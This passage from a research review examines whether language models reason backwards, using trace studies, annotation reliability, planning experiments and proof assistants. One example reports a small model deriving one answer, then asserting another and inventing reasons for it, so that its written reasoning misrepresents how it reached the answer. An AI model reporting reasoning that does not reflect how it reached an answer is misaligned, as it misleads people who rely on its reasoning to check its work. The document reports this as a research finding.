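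They object to relying on intermediate tokens to mean what they appear to mean, which is a narrower position than their tone suggests. They accept that the tokens improve performance and may sometimes mean what they appear to mean. If they are right, a model that writes "To reach the target of 75, we need..." may just be using a familiar phrase. But their cleanest evidence comes from transformers trained for a single task, and it may not apply to large models.

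### The sceptics and the results of 2026

In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The result doesn't necessarily refute sceptics such as Kambhampati, who accepts it and objects only to the usual explanation of it. "We are in wondrous times," he says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

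His own hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He compares the intermediate tokens to words that a person mumbles to jog their memory. A model that has seen enough examples of reasoning steps can piece together a plausible solution. This works best in mathematics and programming, he argues, because answers there can be verified and so used for training. "Most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm," he says. He expects models to remain reliable only up to a certain number of steps, which he calls the inference horizon, and he accepts that newer models have extended it.

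Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite position in the same article. He maintains that the model reasons as a person would, and that anyone can read the chain of thought behind the proof. But Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI published a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. The argument about intermediate tokens is hard to settle without access to the original tokens. Bubeck also says that well-known failures on long puzzles came from a quirk in the training of older models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

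The approximate retrieval hypothesis has to allow a model to combine familiar steps in new ways, because a model can't retrieve a complete proof that nobody has written. Much of human mathematics works that way too. The inference horizon is easier to test, because it predicts that accuracy will fall as the same kind of problem gets longer. Kambhampati made these comments in July 2026, so they don't address the proofs that AI systems have produced since then.

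### Where the views fit together and where they part

Li and colleagues and Krishnamurthy and colleagues could easily both be right, since the former mostly describe finished models and the latter describe how models acquire their strategies. A model might learn a wide range of strategies from its examples and then choose badly among them on problems unlike those in its reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues think their results are consistent with strategies narrowing during training. They also share some of the sceptics' doubts, since they think it is unclear whether a model's text reflects the computation behind its answer.

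The disagreement about written reasoning is partly about how much of it affects the answer. Quanta Magazine reports a study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which between 30% and 60% of the steps written by leading open models had minimal effect on the answer. That is a large share, but many other steps did have an effect. Li and colleagues suggest testing each type of step separately, for example by changing the result of a verification and seeing whether the answer changes. Researchers could test a backward step in the same way, by changing the stated condition for reaching the goal.

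Whether models can plan backwards on request is also an open question. If they already have the strategy but don't use it unprompted, a plain instruction should often be enough. If their training examples limit what they can do, the instruction should help only with problems similar to those solved backwards in the examples. A sceptic would expect the instruction to change the wording of the plan more reliably than its quality.

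What happens inside the network is harder to establish, because a model could trace a path back from the goal without writing anything, or write a backward argument after finding the answer another way. But Ran-Milo and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve their chain task in a single forward pass at every length. On long enough chains, such a model needs intermediate tokens to solve the task. These tokens need not be readable, since researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes replace a written chain of thought.

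Whether a model can discover working backwards without examples depends on what counts as an example. A large model's pretraining data almost certainly includes many backward solutions, in textbooks and elsewhere, so a strategy that seems new after reinforcement learning may have been present but rare beforehand. Small models trained from scratch avoid this problem, but they are much less like the systems people use.

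Working out what each stage of training contributes is a similar problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues supplied their strategies through supervised fine-tuning but also draw conclusions about pretraining, where examples are far more varied and nobody has labelled the strategies. To find out when each element first appears, Li and colleagues propose examining copies of a model saved at successive stages of training, much as psychologists follow children's strategies as they develop.

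## How often reasoning models work backwards in their written reasoning

Reasoning models work backwards in the text they write, but much less than they work forwards. The fullest count comes from Li and colleagues, who scored about 192,000 traces (written or spoken records of one attempt at one problem) for each of their 28 elements of reasoning. Two other studies from 2026 show which related behaviours are more common in reasoning models and how reliably such behaviours can be labelled, but they don't count backward chaining.

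### A count in models and people

The traces come from 18 sources, which Li and colleagues list as models. Sixteen are downloadable language models, which each solved the same 10,597 text problems. Another is a model that answers questions about sound recordings. The last is a curated dataset rather than a model. It supplied 18,000 traces about images, and its makers wrote parts of it from templates and refined those parts with commercial models. The language models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

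To compare models with people, Li and colleagues wrote 30 problems that need no special knowledge. Ten are story problems, in which the solver has to find the numbers and apply a formula. Ten ask for a diagnosis and a remedy. In one, a close friend is warm in person but takes a day or two to answer messages, and the solver has to explain why and suggest what to do. The other ten are case analyses, with several interested parties and no single right answer. They recruited 240 people online to think aloud while solving up to 13 problems each, and kept 1,346 of the transcripts. Fifteen of the language models each solved every problem once, which gave 450 traces.

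GPT-4.1 then marked the passages that showed each element and gave the trace a score: 0 if the element was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if it was clearly present. Longer traces have more room for every element, so Li and colleagues adjusted each score:

adjusted score = score × log(368) / log(number of words in the trace),

where 368 is the median length of all the traces in the comparison. This is a mild correction. The median human trace has 326 words and gains about 2%, while the median model trace has 475 and loses about 4%. The table gives the average adjusted scores for five of the elements.

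| | People, all | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, all | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | 1.11 | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.69 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Backward chaining | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Decomposition and integration | 0.86 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.52 | 1.62 | 1.13 |
| Verification | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
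| Backtracking | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

These scores are averages, not percentages of traces. Ignoring the length adjustment, an average of 0.46 could mean that 23% of the traces clearly contained backward chaining or that 46% partly contained it, with none in the rest. So roughly a quarter to a half of the model traces contained at least some backward chaining, compared with roughly a sixth to a third of the human traces.

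Models score higher than people on backward chaining, but their traces also score higher on nearly every other kind of reasoning. The averages for all 28 elements add up to about 26 for models and 18 for people, and backward chaining makes up about 2% of each total. Relative to other kinds of reasoning, models therefore don't seem to work backwards any more than people do.

The human scores may also be too low. Li and colleagues point out that people who think aloud tend to leave out well-practised steps. Someone with a train to catch might subtract the walking time from the departure time and say only "so I'll leave at ten past". The transcript then contains the result of a backward step but not the step itself. Writing such steps down is more useful to a reasoning model, because it can use the text in later passes. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and people probably leave out forward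 steps too, as the physics experts did when they named a quantity without giving the equation. Comparing forward with backward chaining within each group is therefore more informative than comparing people with models.

### Correct answers and types of problem

Backward chaining scores twice as high in models' correct traces as in their incorrect ones, while the difference in people is small. This is weak evidence that working backwards helps models succeed, because correct traces contain more of most elements. Li and colleagues also calculated each element's share of the total score in a trace. Backward chaining's share is only 0.66 percentage points higher in models' correct traces than in their incorrect ones, and 0.03 points higher in people's.

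Some of the remaining difference may come from differences between models, because the figures combine 15 models of very different ability. The least accurate, DeepHermes 3, used only 8 of the 28 elements to any meaningful extent in the larger set of problems. A weak model that writes sparse reasoning and makes many mistakes would produce this pattern even if working backwards made no difference to any single attempt. For problems without a single right answer, "correct" means that GPT-4.1 judged the answer at least as good as one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

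The type of problem matters more. From story problems to case analyses, the backward chaining score rises by 0.24 in people and 0.14 in models, while the forward chaining score falls by 0.72 and 0.64. The rise in backward chaining is surprising, because Li and colleagues say it should be most useful when the goal is clear, and the goals of a case analysis are vague. Two explanations fit the scores. Story problems may be too routine to need backward chaining, just as physics experts don't need it for textbook exercises. Or GPT-4.1 may have applied the label more loosely to case analyses. A sentence such as "for both sides to accept this, it would have to protect the staff" gives a condition for success, but it may never lead back to a known fact.

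Unlike the star graph, none of the 30 problems was designed to favour working backwards. A low score on them means that models rarely choose to work backwards on everyday problems, but it is little evidence of whether they could when a problem called for it. In the larger set of problems, models most often began with forward chaining, in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on diagnosis problems.

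The instructions that improved the stronger models' answers don't settle the matter either. Accuracy rose most on dilemmas, by 18.8 percentage points, but the instructions for dilemmas didn't include backward chaining. They covered seven other elements, including selective attention and strategy selection.

### What is more common in reasoning models

A behaviour can be common in reasoning models without having much to do with correct answers. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) examined this distinction in 15,282 responses from 15 fairly small open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Eight were "thinking" models, the paper's term for reasoning models, and seven were comparison models, most trained to follow instructions without long reasoning. The six tests covered puzzles, logic, mathematics and general knowledge,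 and three of them included images. GPT-4o labelled which of nine behaviours appeared in each response.

Three behaviours were far more common in the thinking models. These models corrected themselves in 21–55% of their responses, depending on the test, compared with 3–15% for the comparison models. They tested hypotheses, which means considering alternatives, in 22–52% of responses, compared with 4–18%, and expressed uncertainty in 25–85%, compared with 4–28%. Thinking models write longer responses, which leaves more room for all three behaviours. But when Nyandwi and colleagues compared responses of similar length from text-only models, the differences remained, except among the shortest responses.

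Backward chaining isn't one of the nine behaviours. The most similar are planning, which means breaking a problem into explicit steps, and goal tracking, which means keeping track of progress towards a goal. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, planning appeared in 91% of thinking models' responses and 92% of comparison models' responses, and goal tracking in 80% and 82%. Nyandwi and colleagues describe both behaviours as largely unchanged, but on LogiQA2, a test of logical argument, planning appeared in 74% of thinking models' responses and 50% of comparison models' responses.

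To see which behaviours go with correct answers, they calculated what they call behavioural lift:

lift(*b*) = P(correct | *b* is present) − P(correct | *b* is absent).

Text-only models were right in 76.8% of responses with goal tracking and 24.3% of those without it, a difference of 52.5 percentage points. The difference was 26 points for planning, 12 for self-correction, 1 for hypothesis testing and −14 for uncertainty. So the behaviours that most clearly distinguish thinking models are among the weakest signs of a correct answer.

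One of the highest lifts, at 80 points, was for confidence calibration, which means expressing only as much confidence as the reasoning justifies. Responses given this label were correct 99.6% of the time. That figure is suspect because GPT-4o was given the right answer while labelling, so it was unlikely to label the confidence behind a wrong answer as justified. Nyandwi and colleagues note that the label was rare among lucky guesses, where a correct answer followed faulty reasoning, and conclude that the label reflects the quality of the reasoning. But GPT-4o also identified the lucky guesses in the same reading of each response, so the two labels aren't independent.

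Problem difficulty could also produce a lift, if models plan less and fail more on hard problems. To check this, Nyandwi and colleagues had small models with 4 billion parameters attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, and compared attempts at the same problem. In the thinking version, attempts with goal tracking were correct 41 percentage points more often than attempts without it, and the difference for planning was 12 points, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Success could still produce the label rather than the reverse, if a model already on the right track writes more orderly text.

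Averages can also hide the value of a strategy that helps only in certain situations. Self-correction has a modest lift overall, but among responses with at least one detected failure, it was associated with a 39-point higher chance of a correct final answer. Backward chaining could easily be similar, helping on the few problems that suit it but barely changing the average across all problems.

Nyandwi and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. The version trained on long reasoning corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, and the other version in 1.0%. A large difference in self-correction can therefore appear before any reinforcement learning, but they didn't make the same comparison for backward chaining.

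### Different definitions of a backward step

Nyandwi and colleagues don't include backward chaining among their nine behaviours, but they asked GPT-4o to label the direction of reasoning in each response. They defined backward reasoning as reasoning that "starts from answer options and works backward to justify". On a multiple-choice test, this would include trying each option in turn, which is closer to verification. It could also include inventing reasons for a guess, which the same study treats as a failure. Li and colleagues' definition is stricter because the solver must reason from the goal towards known facts.

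Consider again the number that gives 19 when someone multiplies it by 3 and adds 4. A model could write any of these:

- "19 − 4 = 15, and 15 ÷ 3 = 5."
- "3*x* + 4 = 19, so 3*x* = 15 and *x* = 5."
- "Option B is 5. 3 × 5 + 4 = 19, so B is correct."

The first line works backwards from the result. The second does the same arithmetic, but an annotator could label it forward reasoning because it starts from an equation and rewrites it one step at a time. The third is an ordinary check, but it fits Nyandwi and colleagues' definition of backward reasoning because it starts from an answer option. A model's notation or a multiple-choice format could therefore change how often the model appears to work backwards.

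Backward steps are even harder to distinguish from subgoal setting. In the puzzle of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, suppose a model writes, "To get 32, we first need to make 8." This sets a subgoal, because it names an intermediate target. It is also a backward step if the model chose 8 because 8 × 4 = 32 and a 4 is available, but not if it chose 8 because it seemed a convenient number and only later noticed the 4. The sentence is the same in both cases, and a short trace may not show why the model chose 8.

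Li and colleagues score every element separately, so the same sentence can count as both decomposition and backward chaining. But GPT-4.1 still has to detect both. Models score 1.52 for decomposition and 0.46 for backward chaining. If a tenth of the decomposition score came from backward steps that GPT-4.1 had failed to count as backward chaining, adding them would raise the backward chaining score by a third, to about 0.61.

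A more detailed scheme doesn't necessarily help. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divide a trace into small steps and connect them with 14 types of link, such as "verify", "backtrack" and "infer". They applied it to 1,260 traces from five models, three of them reasoning models, on mathematics, science and debating questions. They found 161 proofs by contradiction and 2,514 patterns typical of a search through separate cases, but none of their link types is specific to backward chaining. A backward step would probably appear as a link from a broad plan to a more detailed one, just as ordinary subgoal setting would. All the links also run from earlier text to later text, because a model writes in that order. When a solver works backwards, the goal comes first in the text and the facts that establish it come last, so the logical support runs from later text to earlier text.

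### Agreement between annotators

People can label reasoning consistently if the categories are clear. Lee and colleagues had two people independently label the same 31 traces. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.89 for the types of step and 0.92 for the links. Even so, one annotator labelled a sentence ending "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X" as reasoning, and the other labelled it as planning. The sentence about making 8 is ambiguous in the same way, because it contains both a conclusion and a plan for the next step.

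Language models are less reliable annotators, especially of how steps are connected. Lee and colleagues tested several against the human labels, using a score with a maximum of 1 that penalises both missed and false labels. The best models reached 0.87 for types of step but only 0.65 for links. The lower score for links matters because backward chaining often can't be recognised without knowing how a step relates to the goal.

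Nyandwi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with three other language models on 600 responses to mathematics problems. Averaged over all the labels, each pair agreed on 84–89% of decisions. This sounds high, but two annotators will often agree by chance when a behaviour is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement that chance would produce. The average kappa was only 0.46–0.56. Suppose that two annotators each find backward chaining in 10% of traces, entirely at random. They will still agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If they actually agree on 88%, then κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.33, which is poor.

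Labelling errors can also inflate the count of a rare behaviour. If 10% of traces contain backward chaining and an annotator mislabels 5% of traces at random, it will label 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14% of traces as containing the behaviour, and nearly a third of those positive labels will be false.

How well GPT-4.1 recognised backward chaining is unknown. Li and colleagues developed its instructions with two human annotators, who scored an early set of human traces and reviewed the model's labels over several rounds, but the paper reports no agreement figure for the final trace scores. Its figure of 0.59, on a different measure of agreement, comes from a separate task in which two people and GPT-4.1 labelled research papers. A fair amount of labelling error would not erase the large gap between forward and backward chaining, but it might erase the difference between 0.46 in models and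 0.35 in people.

### Written steps and the computation behind the answer

Even a correctly labelled step may not have helped produce the answer. In one example from Nyandwi and colleagues, a small reasoning model had to find the smallest integer *x* for which √(*x* − 1)/(*x* − 2) is a real number. It correctly worked out that *x* = 1. Then it wrote "But the correct answer is x = 3", looked for reasons why 1 might be unacceptable, and gave 3 as its final answer. The written derivation had led to 1, so something else produced the 3. The later text works back from an answer to a justification, but it isn't backward chaining, because the model wasn't using the goal to find a solution.

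Many written steps also don't contribute to the final answer. In the reasoning models that Lee and colleagues studied, about 80% of the erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Li and colleagues' scores include backward steps wherever they appear, so a model could score highly for attempts it later dropped.

A more direct test is to hide one written step from the network and measure how much the probabilities of the words in a later step change. If the later step depends on the hidden one, the change should be large. Lee and colleagues compared these measurements with the links in their annotated traces. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B on competition mathematics, the measurements predicted the links better than chance, but no better than guessing that each step depends on the steps closest to it. Some of the mismatch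 may come from annotation mistakes, or from later steps that repeat the hidden step's content. Still, the result suggests that the logical structure a reader sees is a poor guide to which earlier steps the network uses.

It is also hard to tell from the text when a model's reasoning has gone wrong. Li and colleagues found that logical coherence scores were 0.79 lower in people's incorrect traces than in their correct ones, but only 0.17 lower in models' incorrect traces. So a coherent backward argument from a model is weak evidence that its reasoning was sound. The text can also leave out backward reasoning if the model plans internally without writing the steps down.

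## Whether models can plan backwards when told to

Models seldom work backwards on everyday problems, but they might still be able to when asked. The simplest test is to give a model the same problems twice, asking it to plan once from the start and once from the goal. Ren and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4o, a non-reasoning OpenAI model from 2024, and found that it planned worse when working backwards.

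### The same problems in both directions

In graph planning, GPT-4o had to find the shortest path between two nodes of a random graph. In array transformation, it had to turn one list of numbers into another using a few functions, such as reversing the list or shifting it by one place. Blocksworld was like the earlier puzzle with blocks A, B and C, but used four coloured ones. For a backward plan, the researchers asked for the steps in reverse order, so the model had to write the path 1, 5, 2, 3 as 3, 2, 5, 1. It could attempt each problem up to six times, and it checked its own plans before submitting one.

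The difficulty of each graph in each direction was measured by the number of steps breadth-first search took. This search visits all nodes one edge away, then all nodes two edges away, and so on. GPT-4o did better in a direction when it needed fewer steps, so the shape of the problem matters for a language model much as it does for a search program. Even so, its backward plans failed more often than its forward ones. The table gives success rates over 200 trials. The last two columns are for a remedy, explained below, in which the model swaps the start and the goal.

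| | Forwards | Backwards | Swapped | Forwards and swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected graph, 12 nodes | 82.5% | 74.5% | 84.5% | 93.5% |
| Directed graph, 12 nodes | 62.5% | 29.0% | 67.0% | 80.0% |
| Arrays (shift, reverse, swap ends) | 50.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Arrays (repeat, cut, reverse, swap ends) | 53.5% | 52.0% | 53.0% | 56.5% |
| Blocksworld | 39.5% | 20.5% | 34.5% | 48.5% |

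In a random graph with randomly chosen ends, neither direction is easier on average, so the graphs can't explain the gap. The prompt's format may explain part of it. For a directed graph, whose connections run one way, the prompt lists the nodes that each node points to. A forward planner can read its options off a single line, while a backward planner has to search every line for mentions of the current node. For an undirected graph, each line lists all of a node's neighbours, so both directions are equally easy to look up, and the gap is 8 points instead of 33.5.

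Ren and colleagues suggest two causes for the weakness: models write from left to right, and their training data may favour forward reasoning. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) gives some support to the first. It compares ordinary models with models that can fill in their output in any order. On problems with many branches leading forwards from the start but only one path leading back from the goal, the flexible models filled in the path from its end and needed far fewer training examples. Ordinary models could also reach perfect accuracy, given enough data and a suitable training objective.

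GPT-4o also planned almost as well backwards as forwards when the available functions made the last step easy to recognise. For example, repeating a list doubles its length and cutting it halves it, so if the target is twice as long as the starting list, the plan must include a repeat.

### Swapping the start and the goal

The remedy is to have the model exchange the start and the goal, plan forwards in the new problem, and then convert the result. Suppose the task is to turn [0, 1, 3] into [1, 0, 3, 1, 0, 3]. The swapped problem starts from the longer list, and the model can solve it in three steps:

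1. Cut the list in half, which gives [1, 0, 3].
2. Shift it right, which gives [3, 1, 0].
3. Reverse it, which gives [0, 1, 3].

To get a plan for the original problem, the model takes the steps in the opposite order and replaces each with its inverse. The resulting plan is to reverse, shift left, and repeat, which turns [0, 1, 3] into [3, 1, 0], then [1, 0, 3], then the target.

This works because every function has an inverse. If the functions included sorting, step 3 could not be undone so simply, since [3, 1, 0] and [1, 0, 3] both become [0, 1, 3] when sorted. The coffee robot has a similar problem, because after the swap it would start with a satisfied Sam and need an action that takes the coffee back and makes him want it again. Someone would have to invent that action, with the right conditions, before planning could begin. In a directed graph, the equivalent is to reverse every arrow,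 and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes doing this.

Regression avoids this difficulty because it never needs an inverse action, as the definition in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) shows. *Edit-As-Act* (2026) applies regression to rearranging 3D models of rooms. Its program leaves out any preconditions that the original room already meets, and when no goals remain, it carries out the listed actions in reverse order.

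Swapping also requires a complete goal. A Blocksworld goal may specify only that the red block is on the orange one, so the model has to make up positions for the other blocks before it can plan from the goal. This is probably why swapped planning did slightly worse than forward planning in Blocksworld.

The best results came from choosing at random, for each attempt, between the original problem and the swapped one. With the same limit of six attempts, this raised the success rate by 17.5 percentage points on the directed graphs with 12 nodes and by 9 points in Blocksworld. The paper's abstract reports gains of 4–24%, but 17.5 points is the largest gain in its main results.

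Some of the gain comes from variety. On those directed graphs, mixing forward plans with ordinary backward ones gave a success rate of 76.0%, compared with 29.0% for backward planning alone. The two directions led to different mistakes, and one good plan among six is enough if the model recognises it. In Blocksworld the same mixture lowered success to 27.0%, because the model stopped at the first plan it judged correct and could end the search early by wrongly accepting a bad backward plan.

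GPT-4o could also pick the easier direction to some extent, choosing the one with fewer search steps for 78.5% of undirected graphs and 60.5% of directed ones. But the prompt included the explanation that a bottleneck near one end makes it easier to start there, so this doesn't show that the model would have worked backwards unprompted. The model could take the steps of a backward search once the swap made them look like forward steps.

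### A program that chains backwards

Another approach is to leave the strategy to an ordinary program and use the model only for small judgements. Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, built such a program for logic problems written in English, in which the task is to prove or disprove a statement from given facts and rules. It calls a language model for four jobs, each with its own prompt and examples:

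1. *Fact Check* looks for a fact that settles the goal.
2. *Rule Selection* finds rules whose conclusions match the goal.
3. *Goal Decomposition* turns a rule's conditions into new goals.
4. *Sign Agreement* checks whether the rule supports the goal or its opposite.

Suppose the facts are "Dana is rough" and "Dana is cold", and the rules are "Rough, cold people are blue" and "Blue people are not kind". The goal is "Dana is kind". No fact settles it, but the second rule has a conclusion about kindness, so the new goal is "Dana is blue". No fact settles that either, so the program uses the first rule to replace it with "Dana is rough" and "Dana is cold", both of which are facts. Dana is therefore blue and, by the second rule, not kind. This contradicts the original goal, so Sign Agreement reports a mismatch and the program returns "disproved".

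The program itself keeps track of the goals, tries rules with fewer conditions first, moves on to another rule when one fails, and gives up at a fixed depth. This is very close to how Prolog works. The language model replaces Prolog's exact matching, which would fail on loosely worded English.

Kazemi and colleagues tested LAMBADA with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They compared it with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and with Selection-Inference, a forward-chaining program that repeatedly asks a model to choose some facts and rules and draw a conclusion from them. On the deepest problems in one test set, which need up to five steps and include statements that can't be proved or disproved, LAMBADA's accuracy was, in relative terms, 44% higher than chain of thought's and 56% higher than Selection-Inference's. Selection-Inference also needed 11.8 times as many calls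 to the model as LAMBADA, and it often wasted calls by drawing the same conclusion again.

The proofs differed even more than the answers. Of 50 correct chain-of-thought answers the researchers read, only 28% had a valid proof, while LAMBADA's proofs were mostly valid. They then asked PaLM to write proofs from the goal back to the facts in a single response, without the program. Its answers were about as accurate as with forward proofs, but the proofs were substantially worse. LAMBADA's success therefore shows that backward chaining suits these problems and that PaLM could do the individual steps, but not that PaLM could manage a backward search by itself. Even the steps required a large model, since accuracy on some of the four jobs fell almost to chance with an 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM.

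### Newer methods and the comparisons they lack

More recent methods leave more of the backward reasoning to the model. *Reason from Future* (Xu, Zheng et al., 2025) alternates between backward and forward reasoning. In one of its puzzles, the model has to make 24 from 1, 3, 6 and 11. When prompted to reason backward, the model suggests 2 × 12 as a possible last step, so the new target is to have 2 and 12. When prompted to reason forward, it gives one step towards that target, such as 1 + 11 = 12, which leaves 6 ÷ 3 = 2 to finish. A program outside the model alternates the prompts, has the model check whether the forward steps have reached the target, and keeps a list of failed attempts to avoid.

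With Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, this method solved 89% of such puzzles, compared with 19% for a competing method that reasons only forwards. It scored 83.8% on grade-school word problems, where chain of thought scored 75.6%. But when Xu, Zheng and colleagues had the model write the whole backward chain before any forward steps, the score fell to 69.8%, below chain of thought. They think a long backward chain goes wrong because it gets no new information from forward steps. PaLM's poor backward proofs suggest the same difficulty.

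It is less clear how much the backward direction contributes to the method's success. None of the competing methods uses the same loop with a forward hint instead of a backward one, so some of the improvement could come from the extra calls and checks.

*From Hypothesis to Premises* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. Its system translates the clearest sentences of a logic problem into formal notation, leaves the rest in English, and prompts a model to reason from the conclusion back to the premises, checking each step. On five sets of problems, the backward version was 4 to 8 percentage points more accurate than a forward version with the same check, though the comparison apparently used only GPT-4. The forward version also used ordinary chain-of-thought prompting rather than a matching step-by-step loop, so direction was not the only difference.

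The method also has a logical problem, because the system assumes that the conclusion is true and checks whether it agrees or conflicts with the premises. Although a conflict refutes the conclusion, agreement doesn't prove it. For example, rain would make the street wet, but the street may be wet because someone washed it. Backward chaining means looking for what would be *enough* to establish the conclusion, and the published algorithm doesn't guarantee that the model does this instead of working out what would follow from the conclusion. Greek geometers faced the same problem, which is why they reversed their analysis to obtain a proof.

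The whole system's advantage over chain of thought also shrinks with a stronger model, from about 14 percentage points with GPT-4 to about 6 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, averaged over the five sets.

### Goals in a proof assistant

Mathematicians use a similar division of labour in proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. In Lean, one of the most popular, the user starts with a goal and enters commands called tactics. Many tactics replace the goal with simpler ones. Here *p* and *q* are statements, `hp` is the known fact that *p* is true, `hpq` is the known fact that *p* implies *q*, and the goal is to prove "*q* and *p*":

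```
example (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hpq : p → q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · apply hpq
    exact hp
  · exact hp
```

The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two, *q* and *p*. Since *p* implies *q*, `apply hpq` replaces the goal *q* with *p*, and `exact hp` finishes it because *p* is already known. The last line does the same for the other goal. After each tactic, Lean computes what remains to be proved.

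AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in full in 2025, learned to prove theorems in this way. Its network receives the current goals and known facts and suggests tactics, Lean applies them, and a search program decides which of the resulting goals to pursue. Much of any resemblance between the record of a successful proof and expert backward chaining comes from this interface. The network has to learn which tactic suits which goal, while Lean keeps track of the goals, which PaLM did badly. A model that writes a complete Lean proof without seeing the intermediate goals has to keep track of them itself, so its success is better evidence of the model's own ability.

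Lean also allows forward steps. In the example, the line `have hq : q := hpq hp` would derive *q* and add it to the known facts without changing the goal. Seed-Prover, which ByteDance released in 2025, relies heavily on such intermediate results. It proposes lemmas that might help with a theorem, tries to prove them separately, and keeps those that Lean accepts so that the main proof can use them. It chooses lemmas based on the theorem it is trying to prove, as the planner FF used the goal to choose its forward moves.

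### Two planning abilities

If a model can do the steps of a backward search but not the search itself, planning may depend on more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report evidence for two abilities in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning questions of eight types. Some ask which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others ask what can ever be reached, or ask for a landmark, which is a fact that must hold at some point in every plan. In the earlier blocks puzzle, one landmark is that nothing is on top of A, because every plan has to move A.

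They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. In the version that fitted best,

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulties, and σ converts each difference into a probability. Because the probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on one part and a 20% chance on the other answers correctly only 18% of the time.

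Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which covers whether an action is possible and what it does. They call the second structural enumeration, which covers what is reachable and which landmarks there are. Operational reasoning improved with larger models and chains of thought, but structural enumeration barely changed. This difference matters more than the formula's better fit, since adding a second ability to the formula raised its accuracy in predicting held-out answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%.

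Qwen3.5-27B's results on questions about reachable states help to locate the weakness. The model answered 56.9% correctly with a chain of thought, and 70.0% when the prompt included a verified list of reachable states. When it had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program misdescribed the problem or searched it incorrectly.

Backward planning probably needs both abilities. Checking an action's preconditions is operational reasoning, but finding every action that could have come last is a form of enumeration. Planning programs also often find landmarks by working back from the goal. So larger models might not automatically become better backward planners. This is only an inference, because the study didn't vary the direction of planning and tested no model above 27 billion parameters.

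Stronger models may also behave differently. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that, without reasoning, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 were better at judging proposed answers than at listing all acceptable ones. With reasoning on, the gap on one type of problem closed for GPT-5.1 and nearly closed for Opus.

### Tests of newer models

Some recent models start from the goal without being told to. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), a Google model had to put block 3 on block 16 in a problem with 50 blocks. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model started with the goal, looked for those two blocks, and then worked out which others to clear away. This is at least subgoal setting. It may also be backward chaining, but the summary leaves out too much detail to confirm that.

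Tests of newer models often use "backward" for tasks other than backward planning. *Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2025) tests whether models can reconstruct a question from its answer. *TempoBench* (2025) tests whether they can identify which earlier inputs were necessary for an observed result. DeepSeek-R1 got 96.0% of steps right when simulating a system forwards, but only 32.1% when identifying causes. However, finding a minimal set of causes could be harder than simulation for any solver.

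*The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Its forward task is to predict which lines of a program will run on a given input. Its backward task is to change the input so that a particular unused part of the program runs. On the most complex programs, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 59.6% of forward tasks and 91.5% of backward ones. But the forward task requires every line to be right, while the backward task accepts any input that reaches the target. A model can also solve the backward task by trying an input and following the program forwards. Even a small model that failed every forward task solved some of the backward ones, which suggests that the backward task was easier.

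The hardest of these tests for a recent model is *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to reconstruct earlier moves from chess positions. In seven of the 12 tasks, it had to produce a complete game of a fixed length that ends in the given position. In the other five, it had to find the moves that must or could have come last. Astra failed in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and 18 of 24 when it could run code. These rates exaggerate its weakness, because Pricope chose most of the tasks after seeing the model fail. In the original screening of 58 tasks, it succeeded in both attempts on 11.

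One of the mistakes was about what must have been true before, which is the question a backward step has to answer. Astra found a legal game of 47 single moves and argued that a game of the required 45 was impossible because a pawn on the square g6 would block a bishop. In the known solution, the bishop crosses g6 before the pawn arrives. Astra treated something true of one possible history as true of all of them.

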